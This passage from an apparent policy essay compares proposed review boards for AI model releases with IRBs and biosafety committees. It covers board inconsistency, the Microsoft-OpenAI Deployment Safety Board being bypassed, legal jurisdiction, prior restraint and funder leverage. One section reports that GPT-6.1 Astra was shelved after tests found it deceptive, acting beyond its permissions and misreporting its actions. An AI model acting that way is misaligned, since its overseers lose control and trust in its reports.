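### The same study before different boards

Researchers have mostly tested IRBs by comparing how several of them judge the same study. For *Inconsistency and Institutional Review Boards* (1982), Goldman and Katz sent three deliberately flawed protocols to boards at major American medical schools. The 22 boards that took part differed substantially in how they applied ethical, scientific and consent standards.

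Later evidence comes from real projects that needed approval at many sites. *Problematic Variation in Local Institutional Review of a Multicenter Genetic Epidemiology Study* (McWilliams et al., 2003) compared how 31 boards handled one study of cystic fibrosis. The boards rated its risk anywhere from minimal to high. Seven gave it expedited review, 24 required full review, and approval took from 9 to 252 days. *Impact of IRB Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green et al., 2006) describes a project at 43 sites run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The project only observed how clinics worked, yet one site exempted it from review and another rejected it as too risky. The team spent about 4,680 hours over 19 months getting approvals.

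Some of this variation may be reasonable, since patients and state laws differ from place to place. It is harder to see why boards should rate the same cystic fibrosis study low-risk in one city and high-risk in another.

Abbott and Grady (2011) reviewed 43 studies in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* and found the same inconsistency among boards. They also found very little research on whether IRBs protect participants. That gap is more serious than the inconsistency, because boards could agree with each other and all be too lax.

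Since January 2020 the Common Rule has required most federally funded studies conducted at more than one American site to use a single IRB. This prevents boards from contradicting each other, but it doesn't make the chosen board's judgement any better. AI releases would probably also be reviewed by a single board, because a developer releases a model once for everybody, and nobody would learn whether another, equally careful board would have decided differently.

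### Boards that charge fees

Many IRBs are now companies that review studies for a fee. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested three of them with a fake study. Its report, *Undercover Tests Show the Institutional Review Board System Is Vulnerable to Unethical Manipulation*, describes how investigators invented a company and a gel that surgeons would supposedly pour into patients' abdomens after operations. Two boards rejected the study, and their members later told GAO how dangerous they thought it was. The third approved it unanimously. GAO also registered a fictitious IRB with the Department of Health and Human Services, and a real company then sought its approval.

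Three boards are too few to estimate how often such failures happen, and most of them did their job. The test does show that one lax board can be enough if applicants are free to choose among boards. In 2002 the Food and Drug Administration asked for comments on a partial remedy, requiring sponsors to tell an IRB about earlier reviews of the same study, but it dropped the idea in 2006.

In *Actions Needed to Improve Federal Oversight and Examine Effectiveness* (2023), GAO found that the share of investigational drug research reviewed by independent IRBs, which are boards outside the institution doing the study, had risen from 25 per cent in 2012 to 48 per cent in 2021. The federal office that enforces the Common Rule planned only three or four routine inspections a year, for about 2,300 IRBs in the United States. GAO recommended that the department examine how to measure whether IRBs are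 effective, because the federal government still had no accepted way to do so nearly fifty years after it began requiring them.

A commercial board can lose a customer by refusing a study. The Common Rule's conflict clause covers a member's interest in a particular project, but not the board's interest in keeping its customers. University boards face a similar conflict because the university wants the grant. Anyone setting up private reviewers for AI releases would have to decide who pays them and whether a developer may go to another reviewer after a refusal.

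### Missing minutes

The evidence on IBCs is thinner, and much of it concerns their record-keeping. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons research, asked nearly 400 committees for their minutes. Its report, *Mandate for Failure*, described committees that could not or would not produce them, and some that seemed hardly ever to meet. *An Evaluation of the Role and Effectiveness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (Race and Hammond, 2008) was similarly critical of committees overseeing high-containment laboratories. Hammond had run the Sunshine Project, so the two reports are not independent. Missing minutes also show only that outsiders could not check a committee's reviews, not that the reviews were bad.

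The Guidelines already encouraged institutions to open IBC meetings to the public and required them to provide minutes on request. In 2025, NIH began requiring institutions to post the approved minutes of every IBC meeting held on or after 1 June 2025 on a public website, with private and proprietary details removed. NIH also decided to publish the committees' membership lists itself.

NIH's wider reform of biosafety oversight was still a draft in early October 2026, so committees continue to work under the existing Guidelines.

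IRBs must keep minutes but, unlike IBCs, they generally don't have to show them to the public. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and lets members speak frankly, and AI developers would ask for it too. A workable compromise, based on the IBC rule, could be for the committee to publish its decision and who attended but remove details that would help a competitor or an attacker.

### The board that Stanford researchers proposed in 2022

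The board that Liang and colleagues sketched would have had much less power than an IRB or an IBC. A developer would first post a call describing a model and the research it most wanted done. A researcher would answer with a two- or three-page proposal covering the goals, the kind of access and amount of computing needed, and a plan for managing ethical and security risks. The board's chairs would assign the proposal to at least three reviewers, one of them the developer. The reviewers could question the researcher and negotiate the type of access. The chairs would then recommend that the developer approve, reject or defer the request, but the developer would make the final decision.

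The developer could ignore the board's recommendation, but the wider community would know. Liang and colleagues expected the discussion to sometimes bring up new information and change the developer's mind. They recommended openness by default but left the board to decide whether to publish the proposals, the reviews and the reviewers' names.

This is closer to peer review than to an IRB. Reviewers would judge scientific merit and importance as well as the ethics statement, then advise somebody else, as referees advise a journal editor. They would examine the researcher who wants access, although the developer built the model and has the most to gain or lose from its release. An IRB would treat the developer as an interested party that could answer questions but not vote.

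The two also differ on whether a board's refusal can be overruled. A university can turn down a study that its IRB has approved, so it would not be unusual for a developer to refuse access that its board had recommended. But the developer could also grant access that the board had advised against, whereas the Common Rule forbids an institution to approve a study that its IRB has rejected.

The board's design was weak for practical reasons. In 2022 nobody could make a developer submit to a board, and a board with a veto might have had no industry members and no cases. Liang and colleagues thought a board dominated by developers would not deserve public trust, but one without them could become "untethered to reality". They wanted members from universities, industry and civil society, and hoped the board would ease the developer's burden by sharing responsibility for setting standards.

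They also expected norms to grow out of individual decisions, somewhat as case law does. Each decision would concern a particular researcher, purpose, model and form of access at a particular time, which makes benefits and risks much easier to weigh. This seems to be the best idea in the proposal, because it replaces an unmanageable question with many small ones. But it works only for controlled access, because there are no individual requests to judge if a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

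Publicity would have been the board's only sanction. It might have had some influence, as the biosecurity board's unenforceable advice on the bird flu papers did, because a developer that publicly overruled its reviewers could have damaged its reputation. But a developer could avoid that risk by never posting a call. The proposed board does not appear to have been set up.

### The Deployment Safety Board

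Microsoft and OpenAI already had a joint release board by then, the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft (2023) described in an account of its safety policies for the UK's AI Safety Summit. The two companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 and agreed that any model above certain capability thresholds would go to the board before its first release or use in a product. Their teams prepared files for the board recording how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, including the results of adversarial testing and, where appropriate, outside evaluations. Microsoft wrote that the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft then ran its own safety review of each product built on a model, since it could add further protections there.

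On paper this was more demanding than the Stanford proposal, because it covered the model itself and applied before release. But it was a private arrangement between two companies that both expected to make money from the models. It did not require them to report a breach to anyone outside, whereas an IRB's institution must report serious violations to federal officials.

The arrangement reportedly failed in 2022, its second year, when Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without telling them or getting the board's clearance. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. This account comes from Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation.

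In early 2023, Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, based on "earlier models". It later denied that the test had involved GPT-4, then confirmed that it had, as Madhyamam Online also reports. The first statement may have been accurate, since a test that began in 2020 could have moved to a newer model later, but it gave readers no reason to suspect that Microsoft had used an unreleased model in India.

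Most accounts of the episode from inside OpenAI come from people who have since left. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes The New Yorker's account of how Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about it. An employee took her aside after a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. The chief executive, Sam Altman, had briefed the directors for hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the matter "just was kind of completely ignored".

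Users noticed that something was wrong. Fortune (2023) reported that people in India had apparently come across the chatbot months before February 2023, when it called itself Sydney and declared its love for a New York Times columnist in a widely publicised conversation. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft that building an early version of its model into Bing could produce inaccurate or bizarre answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*. Microsoft launched the product anyway, so OpenAI evidently could not stop its partner by giving advice, whether or not the safety board approved the launch.

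TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the India test among the warning signs that led OpenAI's board of directors to dismiss Altman in November 2023, though he was back within days. The directors learned of the test by chance, long after users had tried the model.

A second reported attempt to get around the safety board came from within OpenAI. Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), she said Altman had told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered no. Musk's lawyers also claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review. Piedmont Exedra reports that they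 asked an expert on non-profit governance to assume this was true, and he replied that a board of directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The claim about GPT-4 Turbo is one litigant's allegation, and Murati's testimony, though given under oath, is one side's recollection. The evidence that the board was bypassed in India is much stronger, since Microsoft confirmed using the model there. The board may well have done useful work on the models that reached it, but these episodes cast doubt on whether it could insist on seeing a model that an executive or a partner wanted to release quickly.

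### Who decided on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in the company's internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, went beyond the tasks it had permission to do without checking back, and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes relied on external tools when that was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had to trade off persistence at hard tasks against the risk of unauthorised actions, and that this model "didn't quite meet the bar".

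OpenAI made the decision itself. The press reports quoted Jain's reasons but did not name any committee or executive as the decision-maker. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide, overseen by a committee of directors. This arrangement is roughly the same as Stanford's, but it has no outside reviewers and no promise to reveal when the leaders reject the advice.

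OpenAI's decision to scrap the release of Astra 6.1 was costly, which counts in its favour. It came a day before the company's annual developer conference (Israel National News, *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*). Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company but calls it "incredibly worrying" that the choice was OpenAI's at all. Jackson argues that developers have a strong financial incentive to offer the best model available, that some OpenAI users were already promising to switch to Anthropic, and that trailing companies have even more reason to ignore safety concerns. Jackson wants regulation that lets governments assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

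Under IRB rules, a hospital may cancel an approved trial on its own, since it doesn't need an outside board's permission to be more cautious. By the same standard, OpenAI was entitled to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra on its own. Jackson's worry is that a company will release a model despite bad test results. An IRB could have stopped a hospital at that point, but OpenAI didn't need any outside reviewer's approval. OpenAI has said that it will use the same underlying model for later versions of GPT-6.

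## Whose work the rules cover

No rule required OpenAI to submit GPT-6.1 Astra to an outside board. American biomedicine also has no single rule that covers everyone. It has several, which apply to people because of the grants they accept, the products they want to sell or the microbes they keep. A laboratory that none of these rules covers can do a good deal of risky work without asking a board.

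### The Common Rule and the Food and Drug Administration

The Common Rule began as a regulation of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). In 1991, according to HHS, 14 other federal departments and agencies adopted the same text, so each agency applies its own copy. The Justice Department's copy, published as eCFR's *§ 46.101 To what does this policy apply?*, covers research on human subjects that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. The rule does not apply to other research, however many people take part.

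Many universities do more than the rule requires and send every study of human subjects to their IRB, whoever funds it. For years they could formalise this by ticking a box on the assurance, a written promise of compliance that they file with the government. HHS decided to drop the box when it revised the rule in 2017, though a university can still follow the same standard as its own policy. In 2015, federal agencies had also proposed extending the rule to every clinical trial at an institution that takes federal research money, but they left that out of the final version. Some states go further than the federal rule, including Maryland, where a 2002 law requires anyone doing research on people to follow the Common Rule's standards, with or without federal money.

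The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees privately funded research by regulating the product being tested. Its regulations normally require anyone testing an unapproved drug or medical device on people to get an IRB's approval, even if a company pays for everything. The company has a strong reason to comply, because it cannot sell the product without the FDA's permission and the agency can refuse to consider data from a trial that no board approved. Commercial IRBs probably get much of their business because of this requirement.

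The FDA's authority depends on what the maker intends the product to do. Software sold to diagnose a disease can be a medical device. A general-purpose language model usually is not, even if many people ask it about their symptoms, because its developer does not offer it for that purpose. A hospital that tested such a model as a diagnostic tool might need IRB review, but the developer could release the model without it.

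### Institutions that take NIH money

The NIH Guidelines cover all research with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA at any institution that receives any NIH support for such research (NIH, 2024). A biotechnology company with one NIH grant for recombinant research must therefore follow them in all its recombinant work, including projects it funds with its own money. A competitor that has never taken an NIH grant has no such duty.

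The Guidelines also apply to a test of a recombinant product on people if the institution that developed the product with NIH money sponsors or takes part in the test, but not if it only supplies the material. They cover work abroad that NIH pays for. Researchers there must obey the host country's rules. If the country has none, a review body must approve the project and a national authority must accept it in writing.

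NIH would keep this basis in its draft policy of August 2026, which would still bind only institutions that NIH supports.

The rest of American biosafety policy has much the same gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties governs laboratory biosafety, and that federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research. The main exception is a programme for listed pathogens.

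A president can order agencies to change how they spend money but cannot give them powers that Congress has withheld. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), an executive order issued that May, called for a strategy to limit dangerous gain-of-function research done without federal money and gave officials 180 days to propose legislation to provide any missing authority. More than 14 months later, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) acknowledged in a footnote that stopping all such research would still require a statute.

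Under that policy, an institution that receives federal life-science funding must report any dangerous gain-of-function work among its privately funded projects to its main funding agency every year. But the ban covers only federally funded work, so the U.S. Government merely encourages the institution to prevent and stop the private projects. Institutions with no federal funding are "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight, and failing to do so may count against them if they apply for federal money later. Some legislation before Congress in 2025 had the same limit. The Risky Research Review Act would have created a national board to review high-risk biology, but only in proposals for federal funding.

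### The argument over private laboratories after 1976

People noticed this gap as soon as NIH issued its Guidelines in June 1976, because drug companies were starting to use recombinant DNA.

The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the first binding rule for private laboratories. Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory there for moderate-risk recombinant DNA work, and some of its biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings in the summer of 1976, and the city council asked for a pause in the riskier experiments. The city then appointed a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board of eight residents, including a nurse, a doctor, an engineer and the owner of a heating oil business. None was a molecular biologist. After months of questioning scientists on both sides, the board unanimously recommended in January 1977 that the work go ahead under the NIH Guidelines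 with some extra precautions.

The council turned this into an ordinance in February 1977. It applied the Guidelines to everyone doing recombinant DNA work in the city, with or without a grant, and set up a local biohazards committee. Several other towns and the states of New York and Maryland passed similar rules. Cambridge revised its ordinance in 1981 to deal with commercial production, and the city later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. The ordinance may have helped, since companies knew what the city would require, though being near Harvard and MIT surely mattered more.

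The Cambridge board is in some ways a better model for AI than Asilomar. Its members had no stake in the research, took the time to understand it, and did not simply vote for a ban. But their task was much easier than reviewing language models would be. A laboratory has a fixed location and the feared harm was local, so a city could reasonably claim authority over it. A city that forbade a developer to publish a model's weights would achieve little if the developer could publish them from the next town.

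Congress tried to write a national rule in the same years. A committee of federal agencies concluded in March 1977 that no existing law clearly covered all recombinant DNA research, and it recommended a new one. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills. Senator Edward Kennedy's would have created an independent national commission to regulate the work, and Representative Paul Rogers's would have given the job to the health department. Both would have covered private companies. Their supporters disagreed about issues including whether places like Cambridge could keep their own stricter rules.

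Many biologists who had accepted the Guidelines campaigned against the bills, and new evidence supported them. Experts who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill that autumn. A revised House bill passed committee in 1978 but never came to a floor vote.

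In 1980 NIH filled part of the gap by adding a section on voluntary compliance to the Guidelines, under which a company could register a biosafety committee and ask NIH to approve its experiments. The section included protection for trade secrets, which had been one of industry's main worries. It is still in the Guidelines and lets a company consult NIH about confidentiality before submitting anything. Companies had no legal duty to take part, but Congress had come close to regulating them, and local residents were more likely to accept a laboratory that followed a known standard.

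In 1984 a federal judge blocked a University of California field test of bacteria modified to protect crops from frost, because NIH had approved it without properly studying the environmental effects. His order did not stop private companies, which were not bound by NIH's rules. But the Environmental Protection Agency had claimed authority under pesticide law by the time Advanced Genetic Sciences became the first to spray such bacteria outdoors, in 1987, so the company needed a federal permit. The agency had already fined it for an unauthorised test on trees on the roof of its building. Regulators eventually covered much commercial biotechnology through laws about particular products, without a general law on recombinant DNA.

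### A statute that follows the pathogen

Congress did act on a narrower danger. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with links to white supremacist groups, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a culture supplier. Owning the bacteria was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over the order. A 1996 law required the government to control transfers of dangerous pathogens, and after the anthrax letters of 2001 Congress extended the controls to possession.

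Under the resulting Federal Select Agent Program, anyone who possesses, uses or transfers a listed pathogen or toxin must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture, though small amounts of some toxins are exempt. The FBI checks the people who will have access. The rules apply to universities, companies and private individuals, regardless of who funds the work. The Congressional Research Service calls the programme a partial exception to the general lack of law because it covers only the listed agents.

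In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a serious bacterial disease, after cleaning a chamber used to expose mice to the germ. These rules required the university to report the infection at once, but it did not. Later that year blood tests suggested that three other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever, and the university did not report that either. Edward Hammond of the Sunshine Project, the group that had asked hundreds of biosafety committees for their minutes, found out by requesting documents under the state's public records law. The university reported the infection in April 2007. The CDC suspended all the university's work with listed agents that summer, and the university later paid a large fine.

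The statute gave the CDC power over the whole institution, which a voluntary scheme would not have done. But the inspectors depended on the university to tell them about infections, and a campaigner uncovered the failure through a public records request, which he could make because Texas A&M is a public university. Private companies do not have to answer such requests, so a similar law for AI developers would need another way to uncover problems, such as inspections or protection for employees who report them.

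A possession rule would suit unreleased models better than released ones. A developer that holds the only copy of a dangerous model's weights is in much the same position as a laboratory that stores plague bacteria, and could be required to register the model, secure it, check who has access and report accidents. Once the weights are public, there may be thousands of holders, most of them unknown. A list of covered models would also be harder to write than a list of pathogens, because a laboratory can identify a named pathogen, whereas a model can quickly be renamed, altered or merged with another.

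### Facebook's experiment of 2012

A Facebook experiment brought wide public attention to the Common Rule's dependence on federal money. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users without telling them, showing some users fewer posts with positive words and others fewer posts with negative words. Users who saw fewer positive posts then wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and the reverse happened in the other group. The effects were about a tenth of a percentage point or less. Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in June 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who had worked on the study at Cornell University.

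The study was an experiment on human subjects, and the researchers published it to add to general knowledge, but no IRB reviewed it before it ran. Facebook was a private company spending its own money, so the Common Rule did not apply to it. Cornell's board decided that it did not need to review the study either, because Cornell's researchers had seen only the results and had not dealt with the users or their data. Cornell had at first announced that the Army Research Office helped pay for the work, then corrected itself and said there had been no outside funding. If the first statement had been true, the Common Rule would probably have applied to the same experiment, because the Defense Department is one of the agencies that adopted the rule.

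The journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, published an expression of concern. Its editor acknowledged that Facebook had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but worried that the company had not obtained informed consent or let people opt out. Two law professors, James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, argued that Facebook had broken the Maryland law, which applies regardless of who funds the research. Maryland is not known to have taken action against the company.

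Review might not have stopped the experiment. A group of bioethicists led by Michelle Meyer wrote in *Nature* that an IRB could properly have approved it without full consent, since the risk was small and telling people would have spoiled the result. They also warned that an outcry over a published study would lead companies to keep such studies private. Companies constantly test product changes on some users, and people hear about it only when somebody publishes. Facebook said later in 2014 that it would review its research more carefully, with a panel of its own staff.

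In 2021 the Partnership on AI cited Facebook's experiment when it discussed telling people that a system they use is part of a study. It also mentioned efforts to build something like an IRB outside the federal system, including a 2019 grant to the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, to design ethical review for researchers who want access to corporate data. That review would not have covered what a company does with its own users. Microsoft's reported test of GPT-4 on Bing users in India was one such case. American rules would not have required an IRB to review it, even if Microsoft had called it research.

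### Companies, volunteers and other countries

Most developers of large language models were in Facebook's position. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson estimated in *Science* in 2023 that industry had built 11 per cent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021. Stanford's AI Index for 2023 counted 32 significant machine learning models from industry in 2022 and three from universities. The 2025 edition attributed nearly 90 per cent of notable models from 2024 to industry. Notable models are not necessarily the largest, so this figure does not mean that industry's share of the largest models has fallen. The models whose release caused the most argument in 2026 came from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

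Volunteers built some of the other models. EleutherAI started in 2020 as a group on the chat service Discord, and its founders included Connor Leahy, who had replicated GPT-2. It published the weights of a model with 6 billion parameters in 2021 and one with 20 billion in February 2022. Its members had no common employer and no grant for the work, and the group was not a legal entity at the time. An IRB belongs to an institution that can be held responsible, and it is hard to say which institution that would have been for EleutherAI. The companies that supplied its computing power could have refused to do so, but they had no duty to ask for a review.

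BigScience looked similar but was closer to the biomedical pattern. More than a thousand researchers, mostly volunteers, took part in the project, which was led by the company Hugging Face. They trained their model, BLOOM, on a French public research supercomputer, using a grant of computing time worth about three million euros. In July 2022 they published its 176 billion weights under a licence that forbids certain harmful uses. The public funder could have asked for an independent review of the release before it granted the time.

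Developers in other countries were already making models of similar size. In 2021 the Israeli company AI21 Labs announced one with 178 billion parameters, and the South Korean company Naver announced one with 204 billion. The Russian company Yandex published the weights of a model with 100 billion parameters in June 2022, and anyone in the United States could download them. The Common Rule and the NIH Guidelines both apply to research abroad that the U.S. government funds, but they do not cover work that a foreign company funds itself.

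The three ways in which American rules reach biomedical researchers would cover different groups of AI developers:

| Developer | Rule attached to grants | Rule attached to sales | Rule attached to possession |
|---|---|---|---|
| University with a federal grant | Covered, including private projects if the rule copies the NIH Guidelines | Covered only if it sells access | Covered |
| American company | Covered only if it takes a grant | Covered | Covered |
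| Volunteer group | Covered only if a public body lends it computers | Not covered if it gives the weights away | Covered, if officials can identify the members |
| Foreign company | Covered only for work that the United States funds | Covered when it sells to American customers | Not covered outside the United States |

A rule that applied to sales, like the FDA's, would have covered most of the important AI developers of 2020 to 2022, because they wanted customers. It would have missed the groups that gave their model weights away, and nobody can reverse those releases. A sales rule for AI would therefore also have to cover free distribution, where the free-speech objection is most serious.

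### Would compulsory approval be a prior restraint?

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government stops people from saying something instead of punishing them afterwards. A law that forbids publishing a model until a board approves it might count as prior restraint. Mark and Scher (2025) examine this objection in detail in *Governing AI R&D* and conclude that a well-designed approval scheme would probably survive it. Scher works at MIRI and both favour restricting dangerous models, but they set out the opposing arguments fairly fully.

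Whether the objection applies depends on whether a model is speech. The nearest precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s. The US government told him that he needed an export licence, much as the Dutch government later told Fouchier. Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals court agreed that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, could be protected speech and that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new ruling, so the decision is not binding.

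Mark and Scher argue that the training algorithms of a language model resemble Bernstein's program, because engineers discuss and improve them as text. They think the weights are more like object code, the form only machines read, which the ruling did not protect. People do not convey ideas to colleagues by sending billions of numbers. Their opponents would reply that a language model's function is to produce expression, so a court cannot separate what the model does from the expression it produces. People also have a right to receive information, which in American law can apply even when the speakers have no rights of their own, as with foreign propagandists. The Supreme Court has not ruled on either software or the output of language models, and Mark and Scher advise legislators to assume that the protection is strong.

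If a court did treat a release as speech, the form of the restriction would matter a great deal. A direct order not to publish is almost always unconstitutional. When the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971, it lost because it could not meet that standard. A judge did stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works in 1979, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A ban on publishing AI research would face this test. A licensing scheme faces an easier one, if it has four safeguards:

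- clear standards for approval and refusal;
- prompt decisions;
- a right to go to court;
- the burden on the government to justify a refusal.

IRBs would do badly on this list because their approvals can take months and the Common Rule gives a rejected researcher no appeal to a higher authority. A compulsory board for AI releases would need deadlines, an appeal process and reviewers who know what to look for. The difficulty of listing dangerous features, described earlier, would also become a legal weakness, because a board that can't define those features would have no clear standard for refusing a release.

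The scheme's tests also matter, because courts are more tolerant of rules that ignore the content of speech. The amount of computing used in training is a crude guide to danger, but a rule based on it does not depend on what the model writes. A rule that bars models for producing certain text would probably have to pass strict scrutiny, which requires it to serve a compelling interest and restrict little more speech than necessary.

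Mark and Scher think a rule against models that help people make biological weapons could survive a First Amendment challenge. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills such as negotiation, without showing that an attack was near. They compare releasing open weights to this kind of support, since the weights save dangerous people money and effort. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because the ruling covered help given in coordination with particular foreign groups and left independent speech alone. A developer who publishes weights for the whole world is not coordinating with anyone.

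Courts have also upheld limits on software that does something harmful, including programs that break the copy protection on DVDs and files used to make untraceable guns. These cases seem a better basis for review than *Holder*, since a model that breaks into computers or plans a poisoning is dangerous because of what it does. They give much less support for review aimed at the harms people feared from GPT-2. Propaganda is mostly legal in the United States, and Mark and Scher find no precedent for restricting speech simply because it is misinformation. A board that had refused to approve GPT-2 because people might use it to write fake news would have had a weak case in court.

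They expect the larger obstacle to an approval scheme to be administrative law. Courts now want clear permission from Congress before an agency takes on a question of great economic and political importance, so no agency could safely set up the scheme under its existing powers. Biology's regulators had the same problem in 1977 and, by the government's own account, still had it in July 2026.

IRBs have faced the speech objection too. The law professor Philip Hamburger argued in *The New Censorship* (2004) that they amount to a licensing system for research, since a scholar must get permission before asking people questions and publishing the answers. The usual defence is that IRBs regulate how researchers treat people, and that universities agree to the conditions when they take federal money. The second argument doesn't apply to a company that trains a model with its own money.

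## How withholding money enforces the rules

A federal agency that pays for research can attach conditions to the money and stop paying if the researchers ignore them, without having to prosecute anyone. Both the Common Rule and the NIH Guidelines rely on this power, which is called funder leverage. Some breaches and suspensions between 1977 and 2001 are documented well enough to show how it works in practice.

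### How one grant puts a university at risk

Before a federal department pays for research on people, the institution must have an approved assurance, its written promise to follow the rules. Large institutions used to hold a single assurance, called a multiple project assurance, that covered many studies. Johns Hopkins had one that covered seven institutions, including the medical school, two hospitals and a physics laboratory. A federal office could halt federally funded research on people at all seven by suspending that assurance, without cancelling any grants.

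The NIH Guidelines, too, can apply to a whole institution, since one NIH grant for recombinant work makes all its other recombinant work subject to them. In both systems the government holds the institution responsible. If a professor breaks the rules, the university may lose money that funds colleagues who did nothing wrong, so its officials have a reason to watch the professor. The university also pays for staff to run its boards and check paperwork, so the government doesn't have to put inspectors in every laboratory.

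Grant recipients have little legal protection. NIH can decline to pay the next year of a grant, end the grant or attach new conditions to it. The Departmental Appeals Board, which hears these disputes for the health department, held in *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982) that it could not overturn a penalty just for being harsh. A company challenging a harsh fine in court would have a much better chance of success.

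One weakness of the arrangement is that the funder wants the research done. Until 2000 the Office for Protection from Research Risks (OPRR), which enforced the rules on human subjects, was part of NIH, so it policed scientists whom its parent agency funded. According to the National Academies' *Preserving Public Trust* (2001), an advisory panel recommended in June 1999 moving the office to the health secretary's level and giving it more resources for enforcement. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) replaced it in 2000.

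### The uncertified plasmid at UCSF

The first known breach of the NIH Guidelines brought no penalty. Cook-Deegan reconstructs it in detail in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper he wrote for a federal bioethics commission. Under the Guidelines, scientists could put mammalian genes only into plasmids that the NIH director had certified. In January 1977 an NIH advisory committee provisionally approved a new plasmid, pBR322, but wanted more safety data before certification. The news reached the University of California, San Francisco, by telephone. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the United States for six months, took it as permission and began using the plasmid to clone the rat insulin gene.

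Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that NIH had not certified the plasmid. On 2 March he confirmed that he had the gene. He destroyed the bacteria on 19 March on the advice of his laboratory head, William Rutter, who had discussed the matter with NIH's deputy director. Ullrich then cloned the gene again in a different plasmid, which NIH certified in April. Rutter and a colleague announced the success at a press conference in May and did not mention the first attempt.

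The story became public on 30 September, when Nicholas Wade reported it in *Science*. The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported that other scientists were asking how the group had worked so fast, since a Harvard team doing similar experiments was taking much longer. The Senate held hearings in November. UCSF and NIH investigated and took "no further action".

That was probably a reasonable response to a misunderstanding over a plasmid that turned out to be safe, but the investigators may have accepted an incomplete account. In 1995 a federal judge in a patent case between the university and the drug company Eli Lilly questioned the findings of the 1977 investigations, citing documents the investigators had not found. The university's appeal was still pending when Cook-Deegan wrote.

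The timing of the disclosure also mattered. In the spring of 1977 Congress was considering bills to regulate recombinant DNA, and NIH was trying to keep review flexible and local. Cook-Deegan thinks that news of the breach at that time might have led to a stricter law, but that openly admitting an honest mistake might instead have increased confidence in the system. Either way, UCSF had a strong reason to keep quiet, and a funder defending its own rules has mixed feelings about publicising a breach.

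Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, by contrast, lost the use of some of his grants without breaking the Guidelines. He had helped write them but often called the dangers "imaginary". The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, learned through a public records request that NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments. NIH held up his grants for recombinant DNA work for five months while it and Harvard investigated. They concluded that his laboratory had complied throughout and that the agreement had been delayed between offices.

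### Martin Cline's trials abroad

In May 1979, Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), asked the university's IRB to let him try gene therapy on patients with inherited blood disorders. The board consulted four outside experts, who all thought the experiment premature. In July 1980, before the board had decided, Cline treated a woman in Israel and a 16-year-old girl in Italy. The board rejected his proposal the day after he finished in Italy.

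He had also promised not to use recombinant DNA. An Israeli committee had approved the treatment on that understanding, and he had told both patients the same. He used it anyway because he thought it more likely to work.

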